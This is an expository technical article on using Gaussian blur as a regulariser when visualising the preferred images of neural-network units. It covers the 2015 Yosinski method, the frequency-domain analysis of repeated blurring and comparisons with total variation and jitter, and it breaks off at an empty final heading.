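# Blur-based regularisation as a baseline for feature visualisation of neural networks

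## Preferred images and the need for a constraint

Researchers use feature visualisation to find out what a part of a neural network responds to. They start from a random image and change it step by step so that the chosen part responds more and more strongly. Without a constraint, this process produces fine-grained noise that people cannot interpret. Blur-based regularisation, one of the earliest remedies, blurs the image slightly while the process runs. Later methods replace the blur with other constraints, some learned from large collections of photographs.

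Most of the networks concerned are image classifiers, which pass the colour values of an image's pixels through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. The last layer has one unit for each class the network can recognise, such as "gorilla" or "volcano". In earlier layers, a unit can be a single neuron or a channel, which is one filter applied at every position in the image.

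### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the procedure its name, activation maximisation. Write $x$ for the image, as a list of pixel values, and $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit. The aim is to find the unit's preferred image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x).$$

The network is differentiable, so a computer can work out, for every pixel value at once, how much the activation would rise if that value rose a little. These numbers form the gradient of the activation. Gradient ascent moves the image a short way along it,

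$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

and then repeats the calculation at the new image. Researchers choose the step size $\eta$ by trial. Training a network relies on the same machinery, backpropagation, to adjust the weights of the connections between units. In activation maximisation the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search stops after a set number of steps, or once the activation has passed some threshold. Since $a(x)$ can have many local maxima, nothing guarantees that the result is the best image there is.

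Even the 2009 version constrained the image by fixing its norm, $\|x\|$, at a value $\rho$. The input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, which doubles when the contrast of the image doubles, so it has no maximum unless the norm is limited. With the norm fixed, the best image is $\rho w / \|w\|$, which is the unit's own filter. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the images in the dataset. For networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels, they found that most of nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern. A fixed norm limits the total strength of an image but not how that strength is divided between broad shapes and fine detail, which became the main difficulty with classifiers of full-size photographs.

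### Synthesis and its alternative

A more obvious way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, commonly the top nine. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, list several drawbacks. The collection may not contain the kind of image that would activate the unit most. If a top photograph shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. The top nine may also show only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit.

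Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) give an example of this last problem in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. One channel in the fifth layer of their network responded most strongly to dog faces, as its top nine photographs showed. When they pointed a webcam at a room, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthesised images partly showed flowers, but none of the nine photographs did.

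Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue for synthesis because it separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause. Synthesis also gives the researcher control over the image's content and does not require the training photographs.

A synthesised image can mislead too. Ascent usually returns a single extreme example, and for one unit in GoogLeNet (another image classifier) that example suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues optimised for several varied images, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Synthesised images and photographs therefore work best as checks on each other, provided that the synthesised image is legible.

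### What unconstrained ascent returns

Gradient ascent without a constraint usually does not produce a recognisable image. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output unit of CaffeNet, a version of the 2012 classifier AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a random image and followed the gradient with no further constraint. The final image activates the unit strongly and CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency speckle. According to Olah and colleagues, carefully tuning the step size does not fix this. If the ascent runs for long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the noise still dominates.

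"High-frequency" here means high spatial frequency, where spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness or colour varies across an image. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of wave-like stripes, each with its own width, orientation and amplitude. Wide stripes have a low frequency and represent the broad layout of light and dark. The narrowest stripes a pixel grid can hold alternate from one pixel to the next.

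In photographs of natural scenes, these amplitudes fall on average roughly in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, so stripes ten times finer have about a tenth of the amplitude. Many researchers instead plot power, the square of amplitude, which falls roughly as $1/f^2$. (Yosinski and colleagues write of a "1/f power spectrum", but amplitude, not power, falls as $1/f$.) Ascent usually starts from an image of independent random pixels, which has on average the same amplitude at every frequency. This image has far too much fine detail for a photograph, and unconstrained ascent adds more.

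### Explanations for the noise

In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form. Existing explanations are partial and concern different stages of the process.

Yosinski and colleagues proposed one that begins with the first layer. In networks like AlexNet, this layer contains filters for blobs of colour and for edges, with each edge filter having its own orientation and spatial frequency. The edge filters for fine detail respond weakly on average, probably because natural images have little amplitude at high frequencies. The five edge filters of lowest frequency had a mean activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five of highest frequency. These means were taken over the ImageNet validation photographs, all positions in the image and four separately trained networks.

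A second-layer unit that draws on both coarse and fine filters may need larger weights on the fine ones for their weak signals to matter. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these same weights on its way back to the image. If the weights fully compensated for the difference in activation, the gradient arriving at a fine filter would be about 17 times as large as the gradient arriving at a coarse one, and every step of the ascent would favour fine detail.

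The larger weights in this argument are inferred from measured activations. Yosinski and colleagues call this hypothesis tentative and ask for more study before anyone draws a definite conclusion. The hypothesis assumes that a unit's mean activation represents its whole distribution of activations, which held for most of the units they had looked at. They also note that higher layers differ, with most channels having similar means and a few having unusually large or small ones.

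Another explanation is the network's architecture. In many convolutional layers, the filter moves several pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. On the backward pass, each filter position spreads its gradient over the pixels it covered. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows that this coverage is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the filter's width. For example, if a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel along a row falls under two filter positions and the others fall under one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels receive contributions from four positions and others from only one. The gradient then has a checkerboard pattern, and several such layers in succession can produce patterns at several scales. Even when the stride does divide the width, the learned weights can produce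 a similar pattern. Pooling layers, which often keep only the largest value in each small block, seem to add a less regular kind of noise.

Some experiments support this. Odena and colleagues ran DeepDream, which alters an image to increase the activations of a whole layer. They got severe artefacts when they kept the network in one position over the image, and weaker ones when they moved it at each step. They also tried a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images from the gradients of another, the discriminator. A stride of two in the discriminator's first layer led to strong patterns that repeated every two pixels, while an ordinary convolution there led to only very mild ones. The test on generated images is indirect evidence about activation maximisation, but the researchers did change the stride and observe the effect, which nobody did for the weights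 in the first-layer hypothesis. The two accounts are compatible. A checkerboard tied to the network's grid should partly cancel when the image shifts between steps, whereas a general bias towards fine filters should remain.

Both accounts concern the gradient, but research on adversarial examples suggests that the problem extends beyond it. An adversarial example is an image with a small, often imperceptible change that makes a network misclassify it, as when a classifier labels a slightly altered image of a school bus "ostrich". The procedure for making one resembles activation maximisation, except that it starts from a photograph. Yosinski and colleagues recount that earlier researchers had attributed the abundance of strange, strongly activating images to the nearly linear behaviour of networks around any input. An image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours has 154,587 values. If the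 activation is close to linear in all of them, a tiny change to each, in the right direction, adds up to a large change in the activation without producing any visible object.

Other researchers had used gradient-free methods to find unrecognisable images that fool a classifier. A cleaner gradient would therefore not remove every such image from the search space, though it might make the search less likely to end at one. Odena and colleagues suggest a connection between the two problems, since a checkerboard concentrates the gradient on a few pixels and could make small changes there more powerful, but they did not investigate it. It also remains open whether the noise reflects something the network uses on real photographs.

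### Penalties and operations

Getting a legible image requires restricting the search to more plausible images. The assumption about which images are plausible is called an image prior. A regulariser applies this prior and takes one of two forms.

The first is a penalty $R(x)$, a number that grows as the image becomes less plausible. The search then maximises $a(x) - R(x)$, and each step follows two gradients, with a second step size $\epsilon$ for the penalty:

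$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x} - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial R(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A common choice of $R$ is total variation, the sum of the magnitudes of the differences between adjacent pixels. $R(x)$ can be interpreted as $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of encountering the image $x$. Using total variation as a penalty therefore assumes that smooth images are more probable than rough ones.

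The second form is an operation $r$ that maps the image to a slightly more plausible version of itself. Yosinski and colleagues apply it after the gradient step:

$$x_{\text{new}} = r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}\right).$$

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the update as $r(x) + \eta\,\partial a/\partial x$, so $r$ does not act on the newest gradient term until the next step. Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a bell-shaped weighted average of its surroundings, is one choice of $r$.

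Some regularisers can be written either as a penalty or as an operation on the image, with the same effect. The penalty $R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|x\|^2$, which discourages extreme pixel values, has gradient $\lambda x$, so a penalty step of size $\epsilon$ is the same as multiplying every pixel by $1 - \epsilon\lambda$. Similarly, blur multiplies the Fourier component at frequency $f$ by a factor $m(f)$, which is close to 1 for broad shapes and close to 0 for fine detail. A squared penalty on that component with weight $\lambda(f) = (1 - m(f))/\epsilon$ shrinks it by the same amount. This is why Olah and colleagues describe blurring as a penalty on each Fourier component according to its frequency. The penalty suppresses the sharp edges of real objects as well as noise, because both contain high frequencies.

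The operation form is more general. For instance, setting every faint pixel to zero is easy to do as an operation, but it is not a gradient step on any smooth penalty.

### Blur as a baseline

Olah and colleagues place regularisers on a scale from weak to strong. Optimising with no constraint, at the weak end, gives noise and adversarial examples, while the strong end consists of searching through real photographs. Stronger constraints give more realistic images, but they make it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the constraint. Blur is towards the weak end. It needs no training data and assumes little more than that fine detail is weak in natural images.

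Blur is a natural baseline, meaning a simple method with which researchers compare newer ones. If a learned prior or a more elaborate parametrisation does no better than blur, its extra complexity is not justified. The comparison is fair only when the blur has sensible settings, since too little leaves the noise in place and too much washes out the edges. In attribution methods, which score how much each pixel of a given photograph contributed to a network's output, "baseline" instead means a reference input that stands for missing information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) discusses a "blurred baseline" of this second kind, which is a blurred copy of the photograph.

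## The 2015 method: gradient ascent with Gaussian blur

The supplement to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) contains an early use of blur in activation maximisation. In the paper, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made images that a classifier labelled with near certainty, although people saw only static or abstract patterns. They made some of these by plain gradient ascent on the probability of a class, which quickly raised the classifier's confidence above 99.99%.

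In the supplement, the researchers tried to get recognisable images from the same procedure. They first shrank all pixel values by 1% at every step, which lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. Next they shrank the values by only 0.1%, applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.3 after every gradient step, and set the faintest 20% of pixels to zero. Finally, they made the gradient steps smaller and the blur slightly stronger. Shrinking and blurring do not depend on the size of the gradient step, so smaller steps gave them far more influence over the result. Many classes then never reached 99% confidence, but some of the images were clearer.

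Yosinski and Clune also worked on the 2015 paper, which turned these operations into a fuller method. Yosinski and colleagues also changed the target by maximising the score of a class before the softmax, the function that converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) recommends using this score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

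### The algorithm

The network was nearly identical to AlexNet and took images of 227 by 227 pixels. The program subtracts the average ImageNet image from each image before it enters the network, so a pixel with the value zero has the average colour for its position. Below, $x$ is the image after this subtraction. The algorithm has five settings besides the step size $\eta$ and the number of steps $T$: a decay rate $d$, a blur width $\sigma$, a blur interval $k$ and two percentile thresholds, $n$ and $c$.

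```
x = random starting image
for t = 1 to T:
    x = x + eta * (gradient of the activation at x)
    x = (1 - d) * x
    if t is divisible by k:
        x = GaussianBlur(x, sigma)
    set pixels with a norm below the n-th percentile to 0
    set pixels with a contribution below the c-th percentile to 0
return x
```

Yosinski and colleagues describe the four operations in this order but do not require it. Decay and blur give the same result in either order, but blurring after clipping would smear colour back into the areas just set to zero.

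The line after the gradient step applies L2 decay, which implements the penalty on extreme pixel values as an operation on the image. Earlier researchers who used decay alone produced only slightly discernible images.

Gaussian blur takes more computing time than the other three operations, which is why the method has a blur interval. With $k = 4$, for example, the program blurs the image after every fourth gradient step.

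Decay and blur leave an image whose values are fairly small and smooth but non-zero almost everywhere. Even if the main object occupies only part of the image, the gradient at the remaining pixels is rarely exactly zero, so they too drift towards a pattern that raises the activation a little. The two clipping operations are meant to leave these areas blank. Norm clipping computes the norm of each pixel's red, green and blue values and sets the pixels with the smallest norms to zero.

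Contribution clipping instead removes the pixels that matter least to the chosen unit. The direct way to measure a pixel's contribution is to set it to zero and see how much the activation changes, but that takes a separate pass through the network for each of the 51,529 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues used a linear approximation, which needs only the gradient. For a pixel $j$ with colour values $x_{j,1}$, $x_{j,2}$ and $x_{j,3}$, the estimated contribution is

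$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{3} x_{j,i}\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x_{j,i}}\right|.$$

Because of the absolute value, clipping also does not remove pixels that strongly lower the activation. The researchers left these pixels to gradient ascent, which already changes them in the right direction. Setting them to zero would be a large change, for which the linear approximation is least reliable.

### The choice of settings

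The researchers first varied one regulariser at a time, from none to very strong. Each helped somewhat on its own, but too much decay made the ascent fail, and too much clipping of either kind made the images harder to interpret. They then generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked through the results and chose four combinations that complemented one another.

| Decay $d$ | Blur width $\sigma$ (pixels) | Blur interval $k$ (steps) | Norm clipping $n$ | Contribution clipping $c$ |
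|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | none |
| 0.3 | no blur | no blur | 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | none | 90% |

For the "gorilla" unit, the combination without blur produced mostly high-frequency patterns. The combination with 50% norm clipping showed a few important regions on an otherwise empty background. The combination with a blur width of 1.0 tended to produce broad, low-frequency patterns. Yosinski and colleagues considered this last one the best single combination and used it for most of the other classes and for their overview of all eight layers of the network.

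Blur is almost the only regulariser in this best combination, which has no clipping and such weak decay that 1,000 steps of decay alone would still leave about 90% of an image's amplitude. This is a good reason to treat blur as a baseline in its own right, although the search was not designed to measure blur's contribution. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the earlier test in which the researchers varied only blur. High frequencies dominated the images at the unregularised end of that test. One of the four selected combinations uses no blur, but this is not evidence against blur, because the researchers chose the four partly for their variety.

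The researchers judged all of these images by eye. The paper contains no numerical measure of quality and no test with independent viewers. They report that one can guess a unit's class from a set of its images "in nearly every case", but this was their own impression, and they had hand-picked the examples in the paper. They also published nine images for every class and every filter online so that readers could look beyond this selection. The five settings in the table do not include the step size. In the 2014 experiments, the same decay and blur became much stronger when the gradient steps were smaller, so the numbers in the table alone do not fix the strength of the regularisation.

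Some of the images contained structure that blur could not have supplied. In the images for one class, beetles had coordinated body parts more than 100 pixels apart. Yosinski and colleagues therefore concluded that the classifier had learned something about the arrangement of whole objects, whereas others had suspected that a classifier might recognise a jaguar by its spots and ignore its four legs.

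In their more cautious 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues class blur among the priors that match only the local statistics of photographs. Under such priors, an image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper and no whole one. They leave open whether the network never learned the whole pepper or whether adding another shiny green patch is easier when optimising pixel by pixel. Large structures can appear under a blur constraint, as they do in the beetle images, but often the result is scattered parts like the pieces of pepper.

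### The effect of a single blur

The effect of a blur is easiest to describe for a pattern of regular stripes. If the stripes repeat every $p$ pixels, their angular frequency is $\omega = 2\pi/p$. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ leaves the position and spacing of the stripes unchanged and multiplies their amplitude by

$$G(\omega) = e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}.$$

This function is the blur's frequency response. With $\sigma = 1$, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep about 98% of their amplitude, and stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 73%. The finest stripes, which repeat every 2 pixels, keep 0.7%.

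The formula holds for an ideal, continuous Gaussian. Many programs instead sample the bell curve at whole pixels, which weakens the blur at the finest scale. With sampling, the finest stripes keep about 1.4% of their amplitude for $\sigma = 1$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ they keep 57%, compared with 29% under the formula. If the radius of 0.3 in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* is a standard deviation, a sampled blur removes less than 2% of the finest stripes' amplitude at each step, so its effect has to build up over many steps.

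For patterns that vary both horizontally and vertically, the horizontal and vertical factors multiply. One ideal blur of width 1 almost eliminates a checkerboard that repeats every 2 pixels in both directions, but one that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 54% of its amplitude. Strided convolutions can produce checkerboard artefacts at several scales, so blur should remove the finest and leave much of the rest.

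*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) tested several weak regularisers on its agents' networks, with 20 gradient steps per image. A combination of Gaussian blur, random scaling and random shifts worked best, but it did not completely remove the high-frequency patterns that the paper attributes to strided convolutions.

Blur also turns the sharp edges of objects into ramps. One blur of width 1 spreads the middle 80% of the change in brightness over about 2.6 pixels, and one of width 5 spreads it over about 13 pixels.

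### Repeated blurring

When Gaussian blurs are applied in a row, their variances $\sigma^2$ add up, so $n$ blurs of width $\sigma$ have the same effect as one blur of width $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For example, 25 blurs of width 1 equal one blur of width 5. Yosinski and colleagues used this property to justify blurring only every few steps. Blurring with width 1.0 every four steps is roughly the same as blurring with width 0.5 at every step, as long as the image changes little between blurs, and it takes a quarter of the computation.

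Since the method blurs the whole image each time, the oldest content goes through the most blurs. In a run of 100 steps with the best combination of settings, anything present at the start passes through 25 blurs. Stripes with a period of 32 pixels keep 62% of their original amplitude, while stripes with a period of 8 pixels keep less than 0.1%. Any detail of that size in the final image must have come from recent gradient steps. (Blurring only the gradient avoids this build-up.)

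A simplified model shows where the balance between blur and gradient lies. Suppose that the gradient stays constant and that every gradient step adds the amount $c$ to the amplitude of some stripe pattern. A blur follows every step and multiplies the amplitude by $G$. If $X_t$ is the amplitude after $t$ steps and $X_0 = 0$, then

$$X_{t+1} = G\,(X_t + c),$$

and therefore

$$X_t = c\,(G + G^2 + \dots + G^t).$$

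For any pattern with $G < 1$, this sum approaches a limit at which each blur removes exactly as much as the gradient step has added:

$$X_\infty = c\,\frac{G}{1-G}.$$

The gain $G/(1-G)$ is the final strength of a pattern in the image, as a multiple of what one gradient step adds. With $\sigma = 1$, it is about 51 for stripes with a period of 32 pixels and 0.007 for stripes with a period of 2 pixels. If the gradient contributed equally to both, the broad stripes would end up about 7,000 times as strong as the finest ones, compared with about 140 times after a single blur. One blur keeps 98% of the 32-pixel stripes and 73% of the 8-pixel stripes, but in the steady state the 32-pixel stripes would be almost 19 times as strong.

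Under the first-layer hypothesis of Yosinski and colleagues, the gradient could be about 17 times as large at fine filters as at coarse ones. Even with that bias, the 32-pixel stripes would end up about 400 times as strong as the finest ones.

At low frequencies $G$ is approximately $1 - \sigma^2\omega^2/2$, so the gain is approximately

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

If the gradient contained all frequencies equally, the amplitudes in the image would fall as $1/f^2$ over this range, and faster for fine detail. In photographs they fall as about $1/f$. Constant blurring can therefore produce images smoother than real photographs, unless the gradient contains enough extra fine detail to compensate.

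Broad patterns also take longer to settle, so a short run may end while the broadest ones are still growing. With a blur of width 1 after each step, the 8-pixel stripes come within 5% of their limit after about 10 steps, and the 32-pixel stripes after about 155.

Overall brightness never settles in this model. A uniform change in brightness has frequency zero, where $G = 1$, so a blur leaves it as it is. Each gradient step adds another $c$, and the total grows without bound. The same applies to a uniform tint, since the program blurs each colour channel separately. Some other constraint has to limit the drift, and L2 decay can do so. With decay, $(1-d)G$ takes the place of $G$ in the formulas, and the gain for overall brightness becomes

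$$\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

For $d = 0.01$ this limit is 99. For $d = 0.0001$, the value in the best combination, it is 9,999, which is so high that it has little effect in a run of a few hundred steps. Two of the other published combinations use blur without decay. The end of the run or a change in the gradient must therefore have limited the brightness of those images more than decay did.

The combination without blur illustrates the opposite case. Its decay of 0.3 gives a gain of about 2.3 at every frequency, so decay makes the image fainter without making it smoother. The image is essentially a sum of the last few gradients, with whatever high-frequency bias they have, which fits the fine patterns that Yosinski and colleagues saw in it. (This leaves the effect of its 20% norm clipping out of account.)

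Real gradients change as the image changes. Once an eye or a patch of fur has formed, the gradient may weaken there, move elsewhere or start to undo the last blur. The steady state therefore describes how strongly the blur suppresses each frequency but does not predict the spectrum of any particular preferred image.

### The order of blur and gradient step

The 2015 method blurs the image after the gradient step. The update in the 2019 survey blurs first, so the newest gradient step is left unblurred. The survey cites the 2015 method for this example but does not mention the change of order.

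In the simplified model, the survey's update is $X_{t+1} = G X_t + c$, and its steady state is $c/(1-G)$. The gain is larger by exactly 1 at every frequency, because the final image contains one whole gradient step that no blur has touched. These are the gains for $\sigma = 1$:

| Period of the stripes | Blur last, $G/(1-G)$ | Gradient step last, $1/(1-G)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 51.4 | 52.4 |
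| 8 pixels | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 pixels | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 pixels | 0.007 | 1.007 |

The order changes the 32-pixel stripes by 2% but makes the finest stripes about 140 times as strong. Someone who follows the survey's formula literally could therefore see noise in the final image and conclude that blur works less well than it does. One more blur at the end removes most of this noise.

The same problem arises with a blur interval. If the program blurs every fourth step and stops just before a blur is due, the last four gradient steps remain unblurred in the final image. A fair comparison between blur and another regulariser has to specify when the run ends as well as the blur width.

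A final blur does not make the two updates fully equivalent when the gradient changes. The 2015 version calculates each gradient on a freshly blurred image, provided that it blurs at every step. The survey's version calculates the gradient on the image before blurring it, while the fine detail from the latest step is still present, and then adds that gradient to the blurred copy. The two runs can therefore diverge. Neither paper compares them experimentally.

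### Later use

The method soon became teaching material, usually in a simpler form. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto reduce it to a gradient ascent step followed by a blur, to keep the images from looking like white noise. *Class Visualization*, a programming exercise, adds a penalty on large pixel values and random shifts of up to 16 pixels. It also limits every pixel to the range possible in a real image, which directly stops the drift in brightness.

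The settings in the exercise differ considerably from those of 2015. The program takes 100 gradient steps and blurs with a width of 0.5 at every tenth step. This is equivalent to a width of about 0.16 at every step, much weaker than the 0.5 in the best combination of Yosinski and colleagues. With a step size of 25, the penalty shrinks the pixel values by 2.5% per step, 250 times the decay rate in that combination. The last blur is at step 91, so the finished image includes nine unblurred gradient steps.

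Lucent, a software library for feature visualisation, offers blur as an optional term with an adjustable strength $s$. At each step, it replaces the image with $1-s$ times the image plus $s$ times a blurred copy. With $s = 0.5$, even the finest pattern keeps at least half its amplitude at each step, so this is gentler than a full blur of the same width. According to the documentation, researchers used blur in early feature visualisation work.

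Ten years after the original paper, blur was still a standard example of a regularisation operator. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) presents the "blur trick" as the practical alternative to calculating the gradient of a penalty. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, also use Gaussian blur to introduce regularisation operators, and they repeat the survey's update with its unblurred gradient step. For their own images, however, they used a total variation penalty. With a classifier trained on 32 by 32 pixel photographs, this produced recognisable parts such as aeroplane wings and deer antlers. *SALVE* (2025), a method for finding and editing features inside a network, also uses total variation, together with an L2 penalty and random transformations of the image.

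## Blur against total variation and jitter, 2016

A fixed Gaussian blur removes noise but also softens the edges of objects. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who had all worked on the 2015 method, considered its images too blurry for this reason and compared their own blur with the other regularisers of the time.

The 2016 comparison used CaffeNet with the weights that Yosinski and colleagues had published. It covered blur, a penalty on extreme pixel values, total variation, jitter (random shifts of the image between steps), a patch prior (which pulls small patches of the image towards similar patches from real photographs) and two new methods introduced in the same paper. The classes were chosen because earlier papers had published images for them, not because they made the new methods look good.

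The researchers judged the results by eye, which they call subjective. Some of their conclusions rest on preliminary experiments whose images they did not publish. The comparison therefore records what three experienced practitioners preferred, but does not measure how large or consistent the differences were.

### Total variation and edges

Whereas total variation adds up the sizes of the differences between adjacent pixels, a similar penalty adds up their squares, and the two treat edges very differently. Take a row of pixels in which the brightness rises by 1 in total, spread evenly over $w$ pixels, so that each difference is $1/w$. The total variation is

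$$w \cdot \frac{1}{w} = 1$$

for every $w$, whereas the squared cost is

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{w^2} = \frac{1}{w}.$$

The squared penalty and total variation are both 1 for a sharp edge ($w = 1$). Spreading the edge over 10 pixels lowers the squared penalty to 0.1 but leaves total variation at 1, so only the squared penalty gives the search a reason to soften the edge. Gaussian blur acts much like a squared penalty and also softens edges.

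Total variation still removes noise. Suppose that 100 pixels in a row alternate between 0.05 above and 0.05 below the average brightness. The squares of the 99 differences of 0.1 sum to 0.99, about the same as for one sharp edge of height 1. Their absolute values sum to 9.9, so total variation penalises the faint noise about ten times as much as the edge.

A total variation penalty does not favour sharp edges over soft ones. A ramp and a step of the same height have the same total variation, so the penalty will not sharpen an edge that is already soft.

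### The alternating scheme

Mahendran and Vedaldi had introduced total variation to this field in 2015 as a penalty in the objective. Nguyen and colleagues turned it into an operation on the image. Each iteration begins with an ordinary gradient step towards a higher activation, which gives an image $y$. The program then looks for an image $u$ that is close to $y$ but has a small total variation. In the usual notation, it solves

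$$x_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_u \left[ TV(u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u - y\|^2 \right].$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the result close to $y$ and therefore sharp, while a small $\lambda$ allows more smoothing. The absolute values in $TV(u)$ have no gradient at zero, which makes plain gradient descent awkward. The researchers therefore used split Bregman, which splits such a problem into easier parts, and ran 100 iterations of it after every activation step. These iterations involve only the pixels, so they need no pass through the network. The researchers found this scheme more flexible than the penalty, with slightly better results.

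The formula also shows what total variation does to small features. Consider a bright stripe $m$ pixels wide in a row with a broad, flat background. Lowering its brightness by $\delta$ reduces the total variation by $2\delta$, because the stripe has two edges, and adds $\lambda m \delta^2/2$ to the other term. The best compromise is

$$\delta = \frac{2}{\lambda m}.$$

Penalising total variation makes a stripe fainter without moving its edges. A stripe 2 pixels wide loses ten times as much brightness as one 20 pixels wide, and a faint enough stripe disappears. The penalty therefore largely preserves the outlines of large objects but weakens or removes fine texture, whether that texture is noise or fur.

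In the comparison, total variation alone gave fairly good images, which the researchers preferred to those from the pixel-value penalty, fixed blur and the patch prior. Adding jitter to total variation made no visible difference.

### Jitter

Jitter comes from Google's DeepDream program. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of the program's notebook, shifts the image by a random distance, takes a gradient step and shifts the image back. Nguyen and colleagues describe a variant that uses a canvas larger than the network's input, for example 272 by 272 pixels, and at each step optimises only a random window of 227 by 227 pixels.

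Random shifts weaken patterns that depend on the network's pixel grid. Suppose strided convolutions add vertical stripes with a period of 2 pixels to every gradient. Without jitter, the stripes always fall on the same pixels, and after 100 steps they are 100 times as strong as after one. With jitter, every horizontal shift by an odd number of pixels swaps the bright and dark stripes relative to the image. The stripes are then added with random signs, so after 100 steps they are typically only about 10 times as strong as after one. An emerging object keeps growing because the gradient moves approximately with it.

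The canvas variant also favours the middle of the image. A 227-pixel window has 46 positions along a 272-pixel side, and all of them cover the central 182 pixels. The outermost column falls inside the window in only one position.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, jitter often produces crisp, high-resolution images, but it does not correct unnatural colours or stop parts of objects from repeating.

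### A blur that shrinks

Fixed blur did poorly in the comparison, but a blur whose width decreased during the run, combined with jitter, worked as well as total variation with jitter. This is the paper's main result in favour of blur, and it suggests that the soft edges came largely from keeping the blur constant.

Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons for the improvement. Smoothing helps the search find images with more global structure, as Yosinski and colleagues had argued in 2015. Reducing the width of the blur over time leaves little of it in the finished image. Jitter makes the image sharper still.

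The second reason follows from how blur works, since the fine detail in a finished image comes mostly from the last few steps. Jitter's role is less certain. It had added nothing visible to total variation, but the researchers do not report results for a shrinking blur without jitter or a fixed blur with it, so some of the improvement may be due to jitter and not to the schedule. The supplement does not list the blur widths for this experiment either, but a very similar recipe with published settings already existed.

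### Øygard's recipe for GoogLeNet

Audun Øygard made preferred images for the classes of GoogLeNet in 2015. He started from Google's DeepDream code and some changes by Kyle McDonald, as he explains in *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*. That August, in *Drawing with GoogLeNet*, Øygard (2015) combined pairs of classes in one picture, such as a gorilla and a French horn. His code for these pictures, *deepdraw mixing classes*, contains the full schedule.

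The program runs in four phases, starting from an almost white image with slight noise. At each step it cuts out a random window of 224 by 224 pixels near where the object should appear. It takes a gradient step, limits the pixels to valid colours, blurs the window and puts it back. The random windows act as jitter, typically shifting by about 3 pixels at the start and about 30 after the image has grown.

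| Phase | Steps per class | Image side (pixels) | Blur width (pixels) | Finest stripes kept by one blur at the final width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 350 | 2.5 to 0.78 | 10% |
| 2 | 150 | 420 | 0.94 to 0.78 | 10% |
| 3 | 150 | 504 | 0.94 to 0.44 | 74% |
| 4 | 10 | 504 | 0.44 to 0.30 | 98% |

At the initial width of 2.5, a single blur removes nearly all of the finest stripes. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 15% of their amplitude and those that repeat every 32 pixels keep 89%, so little except the broad layout can build up at this stage. By the last phase, the blur has almost no effect.

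Before the second and third phases, the program enlarges the image by a factor of 1.2. Øygard multiplied the blur width by the same factor each time, so that the blur covered the same portion of the object as before. The last two phases follow the gradient from two additional classifiers that branch off earlier layers of GoogLeNet, instead of from its final output. Because the recipe changes the image size, the blur and the part of the network used at the same time, one cannot tell from the published pictures how much each change contributed. Øygard also notes that he selected the best of several mixtures.

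Later accounts disagree about what he blurred. Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization*, credit him with introducing gradient blurring, which blurs only the update. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues cites him for both image and gradient blurring. The code for the class mixtures divides the gradient by its average magnitude, adds it to the image and then blurs the result with the Gaussian filter. This is image blurring, as in the 2015 method of Yosinski and colleagues.

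Øygard's own description matches the code. In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), he writes that he blurred the image between steps and gradually reduced the blur width to get natural-looking images. He calls the blur a smoothness prior and says the technique is much the same as in his earlier work.

### The same blur on different networks

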